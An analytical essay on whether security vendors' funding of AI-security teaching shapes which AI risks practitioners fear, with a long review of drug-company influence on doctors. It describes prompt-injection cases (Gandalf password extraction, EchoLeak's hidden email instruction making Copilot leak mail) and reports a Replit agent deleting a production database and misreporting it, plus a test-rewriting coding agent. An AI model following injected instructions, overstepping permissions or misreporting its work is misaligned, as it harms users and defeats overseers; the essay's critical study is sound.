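# How security vendors' funding of education shapes which AI risks practitioners fear

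## Who teaches security practitioners about AI risk, and why does the funding matter?

Many security vendors, the companies that sell products or services for protecting computer systems, also teach security practitioners. They publish free guides to the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), run webinars, sponsor conferences and help pay for the volunteer projects that rank those dangers. The practitioners they teach are responsible for securing organisations' systems, and range from application security engineers, who look for flaws in software, to chief information security officers (CISOs), who set priorities and budgets. Drug companies similarly pay for part of doctors' education, and medical researchers have spent decades measuring the effects of that funding. A newer question is whether security vendors' funding draws practitioners towards AI risks that a product can reduce, and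 away from harm that starts in what an AI model has learned to do.

A post on the forum of Check Point, a large security vendor, gives a small example of such teaching. A member who signs as Golchin thanks the company for that day's webinar on Lakera, its AI security business, and reports having passed level 8 of Gandalf, a game mentioned in the webinar. The forum serves people who run Check Point's products, so Golchin is probably a practitioner. Gandalf is free and runs in a browser. The player chats with a language model that has been given a password and told to keep it secret, and wins a level by getting the model to reveal it. The journalist who tried it for ITWeb Brainstorm's *Duelling with Gandalf the gatekeeper* (2026) passed the first level just by asking for the password. Each later level adds another defence. Lakera launched the game in May 2023 and says more than a million people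 have played it, of whom almost 17% reached the final level. Lakera also offers employers workshops built on Gandalf, partly as a way to meet regulators' requirements for security training.

Players who talk a password out of the chatbot in Lakera's game Gandalf learn that ordinary language can be an attack. But in the game, harm happens only when a person types something hostile, and the remedy is always another layer of defence, which is what Lakera sells. Players never encounter a model that does damage without being attacked. No single game could cover everything, so this is hardly a flaw in Gandalf, but it becomes a problem if most of a practitioner's lessons have the same limits.

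### Threat models, attacks and alignment failures

Suppose a bank wants an assistant, built on a large language model (LLM), that reads customers' emails and drafts replies. Before launch, a practitioner draws up a threat model, a working account of what could go wrong, who or what would cause it, and which dangers to address first. A criminal might write an email designed to extract another customer's account details. The assistant might also promise a refund that the bank does not owe, with no criminal involved. Practitioners never have time to address every danger, so the order they choose determines much of what the bank does next, including what it buys.

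The criminal's email is a case of prompt injection, in which text or other input makes a model follow instructions its operator did not intend. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranked it first among LLM risks again in August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. LLMs are vulnerable because they receive the operator's instructions and the material to work on in one stream, and cannot reliably tell them apart. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, gives an example based on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attacker sends an email containing a hidden instruction. When an employee later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, Copilot follows the instruction and sends earlier emails and attachments out of the company, without the employee clicking on anything suspicious.

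Excessive agency means giving an AI system more tools, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. The bank's assistant has to read mail and write drafts. It has excessive agency if the developers connect it through an account that can also send and delete mail. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines the risk by the damage that becomes possible "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction", so the definition covers the model's own errors as well as attacks.

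A practitioner can install runtime controls against both dangers. These tools sit outside the model and watch, filter or block its inputs, outputs and actions while it runs. For example, Radware's LLM Firewall, listed in OWASP's product directory *AI Security Landscape*, inspects each prompt for injection attempts and sensitive data before the prompt reaches the model.

An alignment failure is harmful behaviour that comes from what a model has learned to pursue, with no outside attacker needed. For example, a coding agent rewarded in training for passing tests may learn to rewrite the tests and leave the program broken. Real cases are often harder to classify. Under the heading "rogue agents", Sotiropoulos describes how a Replit coding agent made up a maintenance task, deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion. Nobody had attacked it.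 A practitioner could reasonably classify the deletion as excessive agency, since narrower permissions would have prevented it. The misleading answers fit that category less well, because reporting on its own work was part of the agent's task and narrower permissions would not have made the reports accurate. It is hard to tell from outside whether the answers came from something the model had learned to pursue or from confusion, and the two causes need different remedies.

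The deletion was a product-addressable risk, meaning one that a buyer can reduce by installing a tool, without changing the model. The boundary between such risks and alignment failures is blurred, which helps the vendors' case, because tight permissions limit a misaligned model just as they limit a hijacked one, whatever fear led the practitioner to tighten them. In a press release from OWASP (2026), Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's LLM list, argues for assuming that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled and putting enforceable controls around what it can reach. Such controls don't prevent harm inside the permitted task, such as a false report or a subtle flaw in code that the agent was supposed to write. A practitioner cannot retrain the model to prevent this, but can choose a different model, ask the developer for test results on this kind of behaviour, keep a person reviewing the work,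 or postpone the deployment. Because practitioners can respond in these ways, alignment failures belong in their threat models.

### Where practitioners learn, and who pays

In *Where CISOs Actually Train Teams to Secure AI Systems*, Babu (2026) says that AI security training is scattered across conferences, vendor-led sessions, internal workshops and a few online platforms, so every team comes away with a different picture of the risk. Babu is chief growth officer of AppSecEngineer, which sells structured training, and so has an interest in making the alternatives look disorderly. The list of places where people learn still seems about right.

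Vendors pay for free introductory pages as marketing. CrowdStrike's page explains version 1.1 of the OWASP list, an older edition that Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* dates to October 2023. SentinelOne's *What Is AI Model Security?* is a long article on attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone slips malicious records into a model's training data. Near the end, SentinelOne invites readers to request a demonstration of its platform. Vendors also pay for games and courses. CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a competition in manipulating AI agents, offered $100,000 in prizes. GitHub, which sells tools for securing code, has learners attack an LLM application and then repair it in *A free hands-on course on AI security*, and quotes an application security worker at Boeing who recommends the training.

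Many security certificates lapse unless the holder keeps earning continuing professional education (CPE) credits, so practitioners also have a reason to attend any webinar that earns them, whatever its content. ISC2 (2025), which issues the widely held CISSP certificate, offered one free credit for a preview of the AI sessions at its annual congress. ISACA, an association of auditors and security managers, offers one credit for its webinar *AI Security Management* and advertises more than 70 free credits a year to its members.

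Some vendors supply a speaker for these hours, while others buy the slot. A specialist from Google Cloud taught members of Women in CyberSecurity (WiCyS), a non-profit, about the top risks of AI agents, including prompt injection and tool manipulation. Live attendees could earn ISC2 credits, according to WiCyS's *Calendar of Events*. The speaker for *AI Agent Security Best Practices Guide*, a webinar for a chapter of the Cloud Security Alliance, was Christopher Rae, who leads go-to-market work, a sales role, for AI security at Amazon Web Services. Among the sponsored sessions, the *Event Agenda* of one professional meeting lists an hour on AI and data access "Sponsored by Netwrix", which sells data security software, right after a session with two of ISC2's own exam developers. Microsoft sponsored AIIM's *Secure and Govern AI Agents with Microsoft Security*, where the advertised lessons are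 things Microsoft's products help customers do. The sponsorship label makes the vendor's interest plain in these last two cases, but when a vendor only supplies the speaker, learners have to infer that interest from a job title.

Candidates or their employers, rather than vendors, usually pay for certificates in AI security. EC-Council, a certification company, offers one called COASP, which it promoted in July 2026 with *Hack an AI Agent Live* (2026), a webinar on prompt injection passed from one agent to another. The Cloud Security Alliance offers another, TAISE, whose listed contributors include a professor at Capitol Technology University. Vendors' employees can still help write a syllabus, though, so a certificate can reflect vendors' views even if no vendor funds it.

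Security vendors fund conferences openly. OWASP charges between €6,500 and €22,000 for a stand at a single Global AppSec event, and packages from €10,500 upwards include scanners for collecting attendees' details as sales leads. OWASP's *Partnership Opportunities* lists speaking slots at security conferences among the attractions of corporate partnership, for which the cheapest standard tier costs $5,000 a year.

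Vendors' own research is a less obvious channel of influence, and possibly a more important one. The start-up Aim Security found EchoLeak, and Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, found ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce that let attackers extract customer data. Such findings become teaching material, as in SINET's session for security chiefs, *CISO Perspective on ForcedLeak & other Agentic AI Vulnerabilities* (2025). OWASP (2026) also collects exploit disclosures in a periodic round-up and matches each to an entry on its risk lists. The flaws are real, and finding them makes users safer, but a company that sells defences against hijacked agents has much more reason to pay people to hijack agents than to pay them to look for a model that misreports its own work.

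### The OWASP GenAI Security Project

Many other teachers build on OWASP's lists. Its GenAI Security Project has published a free Top 10 list of risks for LLM applications since 2023, and another for agents (AI systems that act through tools) since December 2025. The project announced more than 30,000 members in September 2026, but it counted them on LinkedIn, so the figure measures its audience rather than the hundreds of people who write the lists.

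OWASP (2024) launched a sponsorship programme for the project alongside the 2025 edition of the LLM list. Lakera was one of the first eleven sponsors, along with Palo Alto Networks, HiddenLayer and Snyk. OWASP (2025) announced nine more the following April, and OWASP (2026) announced another eight in March 2026. The September announcement named four, including F5, which had already appeared in March, bringing the total to 31 companies. Nearly all of them sell security, though OWASP's *Sponsors and Supporters* also lists ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

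According to OWASP's public *Sponsorship Comittment* form, a Gold sponsor pays $22,500 to $35,000 a year and a Silver sponsor $7,500 to $15,000, depending on the company's size and funding. If all 31 sponsors had paid in the same year, the project would have taken in between $230,000 and $1.1 million. The true annual figure is probably nearer the lower end, since many sponsors are start-ups and they did not all join at the same time. This is a lot of money for a volunteer project but very little for a large security vendor.

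According to OWASP's *Become A Sponsor*, sponsors get their logo on every document the project produces, joint webinars and access to media partners. OWASP also says there that sponsorship does not affect the project's governance and that anyone may contribute. It makes a bolder offer to sponsors of the project's sister, the AI Exchange, whose listed benefits include a part in developing AI security guidelines, standards and regulations. The value of that offer is unclear because volunteers can contribute without paying.

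Several of the start-ups that sponsored the GenAI project now belong to larger vendors. OWASP's March 2026 announcement lists five purchases: SPLX by Zscaler, Pangea by CrowdStrike, CalypsoAI by F5, Lakera by Check Point and Prompt Security by SentinelOne. Two of these appear in the buyers' own teaching. Check Point runs the Lakera webinars, and SentinelOne promotes Prompt Security at the end of its guide. Under OWASP's terms, when a larger company takes over a sponsor, the fee rises to match the new owner's size. OWASP took the purchases as a sign of the "foundational role" that its frameworks had played "in shaping the AI security market", which is a claim about its own influence on what people buy.

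Vendors' sponsorship may matter less than their employment of the project's leaders. A vendor that lets a senior employee spend months on a list probably contributes more in salary than a Gold sponsor pays in fees. Wilson is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, a security vendor. Cyber Security News names Wilson and Rock Lambros as leads of the 2026 LLM list. According to OWASP's *Core Team Member* page, Lambros directs AI standards and governance at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. Keren Katz, co-lead of the agentic list, managed AI security at the vendor Tenable when OWASP (2025) published it. The project's co-chair holds unnamed board and advisory roles with technology companies, according to OWASP's *Scott Clinton*.

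Other members of the core team work for companies better known for using or building AI than for selling AI security, including SAP, Salesforce and UnitedHealth Group. An expert board reviewed the agentic list, with members from the American standards institute NIST, the European Commission, the Alan Turing Institute in London, Microsoft, Cisco and Zenity. People who understand how to attack AI agents mostly work for companies with a stake in how the risks are ranked, and a list written without them would likely be worse. The mix of employers also means that no single vendor could easily bend the ranking towards its own product. It does not guard against a preference that all the vendors share, which is for addressing the risks by installing a security control, even though they compete over whose to install.

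The project also runs a product directory that visitors can sort by the risks on the Top 10 lists. It held 238 commercial and 40 open-source entries when OWASP published the counts. OWASP describes the directory as a community resource, not an endorsement. It reviews submissions for accuracy and rejects any that mention competitors. Vendors tag their entries by stage of use, and an entry can have several tags, so the totals show only roughly where the products are used. Vendors tagged 110 entries for testing, 93 for monitoring and 85 for day-to-day operation, compared with 27 for preparing and fine-tuning data, the stage closest to what a model learns. In September 2026 the project also took over the Agent Control Standard, which extends the project's guidance towards enforcement at runtime.

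### Teaching that vendors do not pay for

Some security teaching does not depend on vendor funding. SANS, a training company, earns its money mainly from course fees. ISACA charges non-members $75 for a recorded session by Aaron Turner, of the research and advisory firm IANS, on securing AI agents, and members get it free with their dues. Public bodies and universities also teach practitioners.

However, the content of these channels overlaps more than their separate funding suggests. SANS's *Getting Started with Prompt Injection* (2026) introduces its subject as the top risk on the OWASP list. NIST's website hosts slides in which Sotiropoulos, an OWASP board director, goes through the OWASP lists. Harvard's introductory computing course, CS50, has featured Gandalf, according to Lakera. A practitioner who avoided every sponsored webinar could still learn much the same ranking of risks.

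Two explanations fit this pattern equally well. Prompt injection may deserve its place, in which case honest teachers would converge on it whoever paid them. Or one influential set of lists, with vendors among its funders and leaders, may have spread to everyone else. We cannot tell these explanations apart just by looking at who teaches what. The overlap between courses also makes any later comparison harder, because a "vendor-free" course that borrows the OWASP list is a poor control group.

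### The hypothesis as a chain of five links

Vendor funding could skew what security practitioners learn even if vendors are honest. A company that sells prompt filters will naturally fund a webinar on prompt injection, and everything in the webinar may be accurate. Any skew would come from the topics that nobody has a reason to fund. This would lead practitioners to neglect alignment failures only if five things are true, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

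1. Vendors fund much of the teaching. The examples above establish that they fund a good deal of it, without saying what share of a practitioner's learning it makes up. Settling that would take a survey of a representative sample of practitioners, with hours spent per source. The researchers would have to trace the funding themselves, since learners often do not know who paid.

2. The content favours product-addressable risks. The test is a comparison of vendor-funded and other material on the same subject, by readers who do not know the funder and who record for each risk its cause and its recommended remedy. Counting headings would mislead. Palo Alto Networks advertises coverage of all ten risks on the agentic list, one of which is rogue agents. In Gartner's *How to Secure AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* (2026), a free briefing from an analyst firm, the threat behind the title is mostly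 weak access control and prompt injection. Alignment failures can thus be present in name while the lesson is about something else.

3. Learners' beliefs shift. A before-and-after measure of how the same people rank risks would help, and random assignment to a sponsored or an independent course would be much better. Otherwise the people who choose a vendor's webinar may simply be those who already worry about what the vendor sells.

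4. Their priorities and budgets shift. This needs records of purchases, staffing and test plans, because what people say they fear is a weak guide to what they spend. Auditors and regulators also shape security budgets. And a CISO may worry a great deal about misaligned models and still buy a firewall, because a firewall is what is for sale.

5. Alignment failures get too little attention. "Too little" needs a yardstick: how much harm such failures cause or are likely to cause, and how much of it a practitioner could prevent. If only the model's developer can do anything useful, a low place in the threat model might be correct.

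The chain holds only if all five links do. If each link had an independent 70% chance of holding, the whole chain would have about a 17% chance. The links are surely not independent, so the real figure could be a good deal higher, but this calculation is a reason not to treat strong evidence for one link as evidence for all of them. The conclusion could also be true even if the chain fails. Practitioners might neglect alignment failures because their training was always about attackers, which could be the case even without vendor funding.

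In security, the links from teaching to belief and from belief to spending are the hardest to observe. Researchers can match drug companies' payments to US doctors with what those doctors prescribe, but no public register matches security vendors' payments with what individual practitioners later buy.

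## Does drug-company money change what doctors prescribe?

Researchers can match payments with prescriptions because US law makes drug companies report what they give each doctor, and Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older and disabled Americans, records what each doctor prescribes. *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D* (Carey, Lieber and Miller, 2020) cites estimates that companies spent $15 billion in 2012 on face-to-face promotion to US doctors, who number about a million, and another $2.1 billion on conferences and other education. Most doctors receive something, but usually not much. *Pharma payments associated with increased prescribing, systematic review finds* (I.M. Matters, 2020) reports that 67% of US physicians received payments between 2015 and 2017. *Physician Payments from Industry* (Perlis and Perlis, 2016) found that the median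 total was $138 among Medicare prescribers who received anything in 2013.

Almost every study finds that doctors who have more to do with a drug company prescribe more of its drugs. It is much harder to say how much of the difference the company caused, because companies also seek out doctors who already prescribe a lot.

### Resort symposia and sponsored courses

Some of the largest effects come from studies with the weakest designs. *The effects of pharmaceutical firm enticements on physician prescribing patterns* (Orlowski and Wateska, 1992) examined a large US hospital whose doctors had taken all-expenses-paid trips to symposia at sunbelt resorts. Ten doctors attended a symposium on a new intravenous antibiotic, and ten attended one on a new intravenous heart drug. The study compared the hospital pharmacy's usage records for the 22 months before each symposium and the 17 months after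 it. Average use of the antibiotic rose from 81 units to 272, and average use of the heart drug rose from 34 to 87. Other large US hospitals showed a significantly different pattern over the same period, so the normal take-up of a new drug is less likely to explain the whole rise.

But pharmacy records count what the whole hospital used, so they cannot show that the doctors who travelled wrote the extra prescriptions. A company that flies ten doctors from one hospital to a resort is probably promoting its drugs there in other ways too. *Association between physicians’ interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices* (Brax, Fadlallah and colleagues, 2017), a later review, rated the study at high risk of confounding for roughly this reason, because it ignored advertisements, sales calls and journal articles. The review also notes that the heart drug had been on the hospital's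 approved list for about 20 months before its symposium, which the analysis did not account for. And a resort symposium is both a lecture and a holiday, so even a perfect before-and-after comparison would not show how much of the effect came from the lecture.

Ordinary sponsored courses are a closer match for a vendor's webinar. Doctors take continuing medical education (CME) after they qualify, often because they need the credits to keep their licences, and drug companies often pay for it. Bowman and Pearle surveyed the 374 doctors who attended three CME courses on heart and blood-pressure drugs, each funded mostly by a different company (*Changes in Drug Prescribing Patterns Related to Commercial Company Funding*, 1988). The doctors reported their prescribing just before the course and again six months later. *Information from Pharmaceutical Companies and the Quality, Quantity, and Cost*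 (Spurling, Mansfield and colleagues, 2010) reports that new prescribing of the sponsor's own drug, by the doctors' own account, rose by 5.6 percentage points after the first course, 12.4 after the second and 18.7 after the third. The third sponsor's drug was diltiazem, and its rate rose from 31.4% to 50.1%.

Prescribing of some other drugs on the syllabus also rose, as it would if doctors had simply learned about a class of drugs, but overall, prescribing of the sponsors' products rose more. The content of such courses is a plausible cause of the difference. Bowman (1986), in *The Impact of Drug Company Funding*, had already found that two sponsored courses favoured the sponsor's drug, even though the university had guidelines against bias.

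The survey is weak evidence. Doctors reported their own prescribing, and no comparison group took an unsponsored course. Bowman and Pearle could compare each doctor's answers before and after only for the third course, where 121 doctors returned both forms. On the first course, the return rate fell from 73% to 54%, so some of the change there could come from differences in who replied. Even so, twenty years later, the Carlat Psychiatry Blog's *Using CME to Build Market Share* (2008), which is hostile to industry-funded courses, counted this survey as one of only three studies that had measured such courses' effect on prescribing. It also noted that the survey predates the current US rules on commercial support for CME.

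### What the reviews can settle

The early reviews mostly found the same pattern repeatedly. *Physicians and the pharmaceutical industry* (Wazana, 2000) analysed 29 studies and found that doctors met drug representatives about four times a month, starting in medical school. Doctors who attended sponsored continuing medical education, or who let a company pay for their travel to a symposium, prescribed more of the sponsor's drug.

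A sceptic can accept all of that and still object to the inference. *Uncertain Diagnosis*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that doctors who attend a sales pitch may already want to change what they prescribe. A change afterwards would then be neither surprising nor worrying.

Spurling and colleagues, who took the possibility of reverse causation seriously, reviewed 58 studies of information that came directly from drug companies. Of the 29 studies of sales visits, 17 found only increases in prescribing of the promoted drug, six had mixed results, five found no significant relationship, and one used no statistical test. None found a decrease. Two of the 58 studies were randomised trials. Neither found an effect, but neither tested ordinary promotion. In one, a British health authority instructed company representatives to steer doctors towards a cheaper ulcer drug.

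Spurling and colleagues did not give a single average effect because the results varied too much between studies. They also found a hint of publication bias. Among studies that reported a single analysis, 66% found a significant association, compared with 43% of the analyses in studies that reported several. One explanation is that a study with a single null result is less likely to be published. They concluded that they could not say how much company information changes the frequency, cost or quality of prescribing, but they found no evidence of a net improvement. That weakens companies' defense of promotion as education, but a lack of evidence of benefit in mostly weak studies does not prove harm.

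Brax and colleagues had narrower entry rules and did calculate an average. They included 19 studies of practising doctors and excluded students and trainees. In 15 of these studies, contact with companies was consistently associated with more prescribing of the promoted drug, worse prescribing or higher costs. The other four had mixed results. The reviewers could combine data from six studies, which gave a pooled odds ratio of 2.52 (95% confidence interval 1.82 to 3.50).

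Odds ratios are easy to misread. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose 20% of doctors with no exposure to a company prescribe its drug. The 20% is an assumption, since the six studies share no common starting rate.

- The odds for unexposed doctors are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25.
- Multiplying by the odds ratio gives the odds for exposed doctors: 0.25 × 2.52 = 0.63.
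- Converting back to a probability gives 0.63 / 1.63, or about 39%.

The confidence interval corresponds to a range of about 31% to 47%. An odds ratio of 2.52 therefore means slightly less than a doubling here, but the increase depends on the starting rate. A rate of 5% would become about 12%, and a rate of 50% would become about 72%. Brax and colleagues describe their result as more than a doubling of inappropriate prescribing, which is true only if fewer than about 17% of unexposed doctors prescribe the drug.

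"Inappropriate" is also too strong, because the six studies measured different things. One was the Bowman and Pearle survey, and others looked at Danish GPs' choice of asthma inhaler after a sales visit, requests for a hospital to stock a company's drug, and generic prescribing after a clinic removed its cupboard of free samples. When the reviewers dropped the two studies with the least direct outcomes, the odds ratio fell to 2.11, which would raise the assumed 20% to about 35%. They rated the quality of the evidence as moderate. I² (the share of the variation between results due to real differences between studies rather than chance) was 64%, which they considered high. None of the 19 studies measured what happened to patients.

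By 2020 researchers could use the US payments register, and the studies became much larger. *Are financial payments from the pharmaceutical industry associated with physician prescribing?* (Mitchell, Trivedi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 studies of payments. In 30 of them, every analysis found that paid doctors prescribed more of the company's drug, prescribed more branded drugs or had higher prescribing costs. The other six had a mix of positive and null findings. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the relationship is probably causal, partly because all 25 studies that tested whether prescribing rose with the size of the payments found evidence that it did.

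The dose-response argument is weaker than it looks, because the same relationship would appear if companies paid the most to the doctors who prescribe the most, even if the money changed nothing. Evidence about timing is more useful, but only nine of the 36 studies assessed it. All nine found timing consistent with payments influencing prescribing. Mitchell and colleagues judged 21 of the 36 studies to be at serious risk of bias.

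### Which comes first, the payment or the prescribing?

In *Industry payments to US neurologists related to multiple sclerosis drugs and prescribing*, Sayed, Gupta and colleagues (2025) linked payments to Medicare prescriptions for 7,401 neurologists between 2015 and 2019. Nearly 80% of the neurologists received payments, totaling $163.6 million, and the top tenth of recipients got 95% of the money.

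Neurologists who took money from a company had 1.13 times the odds of prescribing that company's drugs. The ratio rose with the size, persistence and recency of the payments:

| Feature of the payments | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Size | $50: 1.10 | $5,000: 1.50 |
| Duration | one year: 1.12 | five years in a row: 1.78 |
| Recency | four years earlier: 1.03 | same year: 1.34 |

These are odds ratios too. The BMJ Group's press release *Most US neurologists prescribing MS drugs have received pharma industry cash* presents 1.13 as "13% more likely", which overstates the increase. If a third of an unpaid neurologist's prescriptions were for one company's drugs, an odds ratio of 1.13 would raise the share to about 36%. That increase is far smaller than the effects in the resort study, or even the pooled figure from Brax and colleagues.

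The recency result suggests that payments influence prescribing, because a fixed liking for a company's drugs would not obviously fade as a payment got older. But companies were plainly choosing whom to pay. Neurologists with no payments wrote a median of 127 prescriptions for multiple sclerosis drugs, compared with 912 for those paid for services such as speaking, according to AJMC's *Industry Payments Linked to Prescribing Patterns in MS Care* (2025). Sayed and colleagues measured each company's share of a doctor's prescriptions, so doctors did not score higher merely for being busy. But their method cannot rule out that companies paid doctors who already preferred the companies' drugs or were beginning to.

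Carey, Lieber and Miller tracked doctors over time, using payments from 2013 to 2015 and prescriptions for a 20% random sample of Medicare's drug-plan members. They compared how much the same doctor prescribed the same drug in different months. This removes the effect of stable differences between doctors, such as having more patients who need the drug or a long-standing preference for it. The increase in prescribing began in the month of the payment, and doctors who were about to be paid had not already been increasing their prescribing faster than others.

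The effect of a payment was small. Over the first six months, the number of patients on the promoted drug rose by 2.2%, the days of treatment supplied by 1.6% and spending on the drug by 5.2%. If a doctor had been giving the drug to 20% of suitable patients, a 2.2% rise would bring the figure to about 20.4%, far below the 39% in the earlier example. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the first covers the six months after a payment and the second combines years of contact of every kind. Still, the size of the gap suggests that much of the raw difference between paid and unpaid doctors exists because the doctors who get paid already prescribe differently.

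Other studies that follow doctors over time also find effects, but their sizes vary widely. *Are Physicians Easy Marks?* (Mizik and Jacobson, 2004) used a related method on 74,075 doctors and three drugs. One sales visit produced about 1.6 new prescriptions for one drug, but another drug took between six and seven visits per new prescription. For cancer drugs, *Nothing for Something* (Carey, Daly and Li, 2024) found a 4% rise in prescribing in the year after a payment, which began sharply in the month of the payment and faded within a year. At the high end, a study cited by Carey, Lieber and Miller used differences in hospitals' bans on sales representatives to estimate that a meal raised cardiologists' prescribing of the promoted statin by about 70%, so an average across all drugs can hide a few very effective campaigns.

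Even the better study designs leave open the possibility that some doctors agree to lunch with a representative because they have just become curious about a drug, and would have prescribed more of it anyway. Adjusting for stable differences between doctors would not rule this out, nor would comparing earlier trends. I would still attribute most of the increase to the payments and the visits that go with them, because doctors' curiosity would have to coincide with the payments very often to produce the same sharp rise across so many drugs. Only randomly assigning ordinary promotion would remove the doubt.

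The stronger studies offer less evidence than the reviews that payments harm patients. Carey, Lieber and Miller found that when five major drugs went off patent, paid doctors moved their patients to generic versions just as quickly as unpaid doctors. Across three classes of drugs, payments made almost no difference to the average effectiveness of the drugs doctors chose, though that average doesn't show whether a particular patient got the right drug or needed one at all. For cancer drugs, Carey, Daly and Li found that payments came with higher spending and no improvement in mortality.

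### Teaching compared with meals and gifts

Most of the large modern studies mainly examine free meals. The typical payment in the US register is a meal worth roughly $10, usually provided during a visit from a sales representative. Carey, Lieber and Miller found similar results when they looked only at small payments, which makes a simple bribe an unlikely explanation. Doctors might have responded to the sales talk, a feeling of obligation or a reminder that the drug exists, and the register data cannot separate these. The difference matters a great deal for security because a free webinar involves a talk and often no gift.

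Brax and colleagues found no difference between the effects of sales visits, sponsored education and gifts, but with so few studies, their test was very unlikely to detect one. Only two of the six pooled studies dealt with education. One was Bowman and Pearle. The other compared 36 hospital doctors who had asked for a drug to be added to the hospital's approved list with 69 who had not. Doctors who had accepted a company's money to attend a symposium had 7.9 times the odds of requesting its drug, but the confidence interval ran from 1.1 to 55.6, which is compatible with anything from almost no effect to an enormous one.

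Studies of sponsored teaching outside the pooled analysis mostly had similar results. Spurling and colleagues found eight studies of company-sponsored meetings. Five linked attendance to more prescribing, and three found no significant link. Brax and colleagues describe a survey of 160 German doctors in which those who never went to sponsored courses prescribed generics 83% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. But only 11.5% of the doctors approached replied, and doctors who avoid sponsored courses may favour generics anyway.

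The review also covers a study of 2,444 Massachusetts doctors that separated payments by type. Doctors who received payments for educational training prescribed brand-name statins at a 4.8% higher rate, while meals, grants and fees for services showed no significant link. Another study in the review, of 279,669 doctors, did find a link with meals. Doctors who had accepted a single sponsored meal had between 1.18 and 2.18 times the odds of prescribing the promoted drug, depending on which of four drugs it was. Both studies are snapshots, so neither shows what the same doctors prescribed before the training or the meal.

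Sayed and colleagues found that prescribing was most strongly tied to payments for services such as speaking at events, with an odds ratio of 1.53. These payments went to the doctors who gave the talks, so the result doesn't show that lectures persuade audiences. Companies also have good reason to hire speakers who already like their drugs, which could explain some of the link.

The most revealing study of company-linked teaching is a small one from the 1990s, summarised by Spurling and colleagues. Trainee doctors at one hospital could attend a talk on Lyme disease by an academic who was also a drug-company executive. Researchers later asked trainees how they would treat several versions of the disease. For a patient with a serious heart complication, those who had attended were much more likely to choose the company's drug, which was the right choice (odds ratio 7.9, confidence interval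 2.4 to 29.3). For mild disease, the right choice was a different antibiotic, taken orally. None of the 22 who had attended chose it, compared with 21% of the 53 who had not.

The trainees seem to have learned something true and useful about severe cases, then applied it to cases where it was not appropriate. The numbers are small, the trainees chose whether to attend, and the answers were about hypothetical patients. But the result shows how a sponsored lesson could improve one decision and worsen another even if it contained no false statements. Counting how often doctors prescribe the sponsor's drug would not distinguish the better decisions from the worse ones.

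Promotion can also give doctors new information. Carey, Lieber and Miller cite research which found that marketing mainly informs doctors in the first 6 to 14 months after a drug's launch, and mainly persuades them after that. Overall, the evidence makes it likely that sponsored teaching moves prescribing towards the sponsor's product. However, the best-designed studies examine sales visits and small payments, and there is no comparably good estimate for courses.

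### Doctors' confidence in their own judgement

Most of the doctors who went to the resort symposia told Orlowski and Wateska that such trips would not change what they prescribed. Later surveys have found the same confidence. According to Brax and colleagues, many doctors believe that marketing does not affect prescribing, or that it affects some of their colleagues but not them.

The doctors may be less deluded than this suggests. In the study by Carey, Lieber and Miller, a 2.2% rise amounted to about 0.03 more patients per doctor per month on the promoted drug, or one extra patient a month for every 33 or so paid doctors. Most of them could review their own decisions honestly and find nothing unusual, while the company, with thousands of doctors on its list, could still earn a worthwhile return. Security practitioners would find an effect of that size just as hard to notice in themselves,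 so their assurances that vendor webinars have not swayed them would be weak evidence either way.

In a Vermont survey that Brax and colleagues include, most prescribers who kept free drug samples in their clinics agreed that samples alter treatment plans and raise the cost of care. Prescribers with samples were also more likely than those without to believe that samples reduce patients' costs.

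## Does sponsored teaching change which diseases doctors look for?

Studies of payments and prescribing mostly measure which drug a doctor chooses for a patient who already has a diagnosis. Drug companies also pay for courses on diagnosis, which teach what a disease is, how common it is and which patients to ask about it. This is closer to shaping a threat model, because a security practitioner decides which dangers to look for before choosing any tool. Researchers have documented the content of these courses quite well but know much less about what doctors came to believe.

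### How condition branding works

In condition branding, a company promotes a disease to doctors, often before its drug for the disease is approved. *Hypoactive sexual desire disorder* (Meixel, Yanchar and Fugh-Berman, 2015) describes three versions of the technique, drawn from the industry's own marketing articles. A company can make a familiar complaint seem more serious, as Glaxo did when it promoted heartburn as gastro-oesophageal reflux disease to sell Zantac. It can remove a stigma, as Pfizer did by replacing "impotence" with "erectile dysfunction" before selling Viagra. Or it can develop a new condition, so that doctors recognise an "unmet need".

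US law leaves room for this because it regulates claims about products. A company may not market a drug before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. But the statement that a disease is common and often missed mentions no drug, so the ban does not cover it. Nor do regulators treat CME courses as promotion, even if the money comes from a company with a drug in development. A typical campaign has four steps:

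1. A company has a drug that it hopes to get approved for a particular condition. It may be an old drug, since approval for a new use extends the company's exclusive right to sell it by three years.
2. The company pays for research that makes the condition easier to recognise, such as estimates of how many people have it and questionnaires for diagnosing it.
3. It gives grants to education companies, whose courses teach that the condition is common, harmful and underdiagnosed, and that current treatments fall short.
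4. Once the FDA approves the drug, sales representatives can offer it to doctors who have already learned that their patients need something.

None of these steps requires a false statement, and a branded condition can be real and undertreated. Meixel and colleagues, who severely criticize the practice, call Viagra an effective treatment. Pfizer's campaign presumably helped some men who would otherwise have been too embarrassed to ask a doctor.

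### Courses on low sexual desire

Hypoactive sexual desire disorder is a lasting lack of sexual desire that causes distress or trouble in a relationship. Boehringer Ingelheim hoped to sell flibanserin, a failed antidepressant, as a treatment for women with the disorder. In 2010, the year the FDA first considered the drug, Meixel and colleagues searched Google for free online courses on the disorder and checked the first 100 results of each search. They found 14 accredited courses with a written component. Boehringer had funded all 14, and 12 had at least one author with financial ties to the company.

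All three researchers read every course and agreed on a list of ten recurring messages. Several were about finding patients, including that women might not know they were unwell, that doctors should raise the subject themselves, and that a simple questionnaire was enough for a diagnosis. Boehringer developed one such questionnaire, with five yes-or-no questions that patients could answer in the waiting room. In one course, a woman who was happy with her sex life could still qualify for the diagnosis if her husband was unhappy with it.

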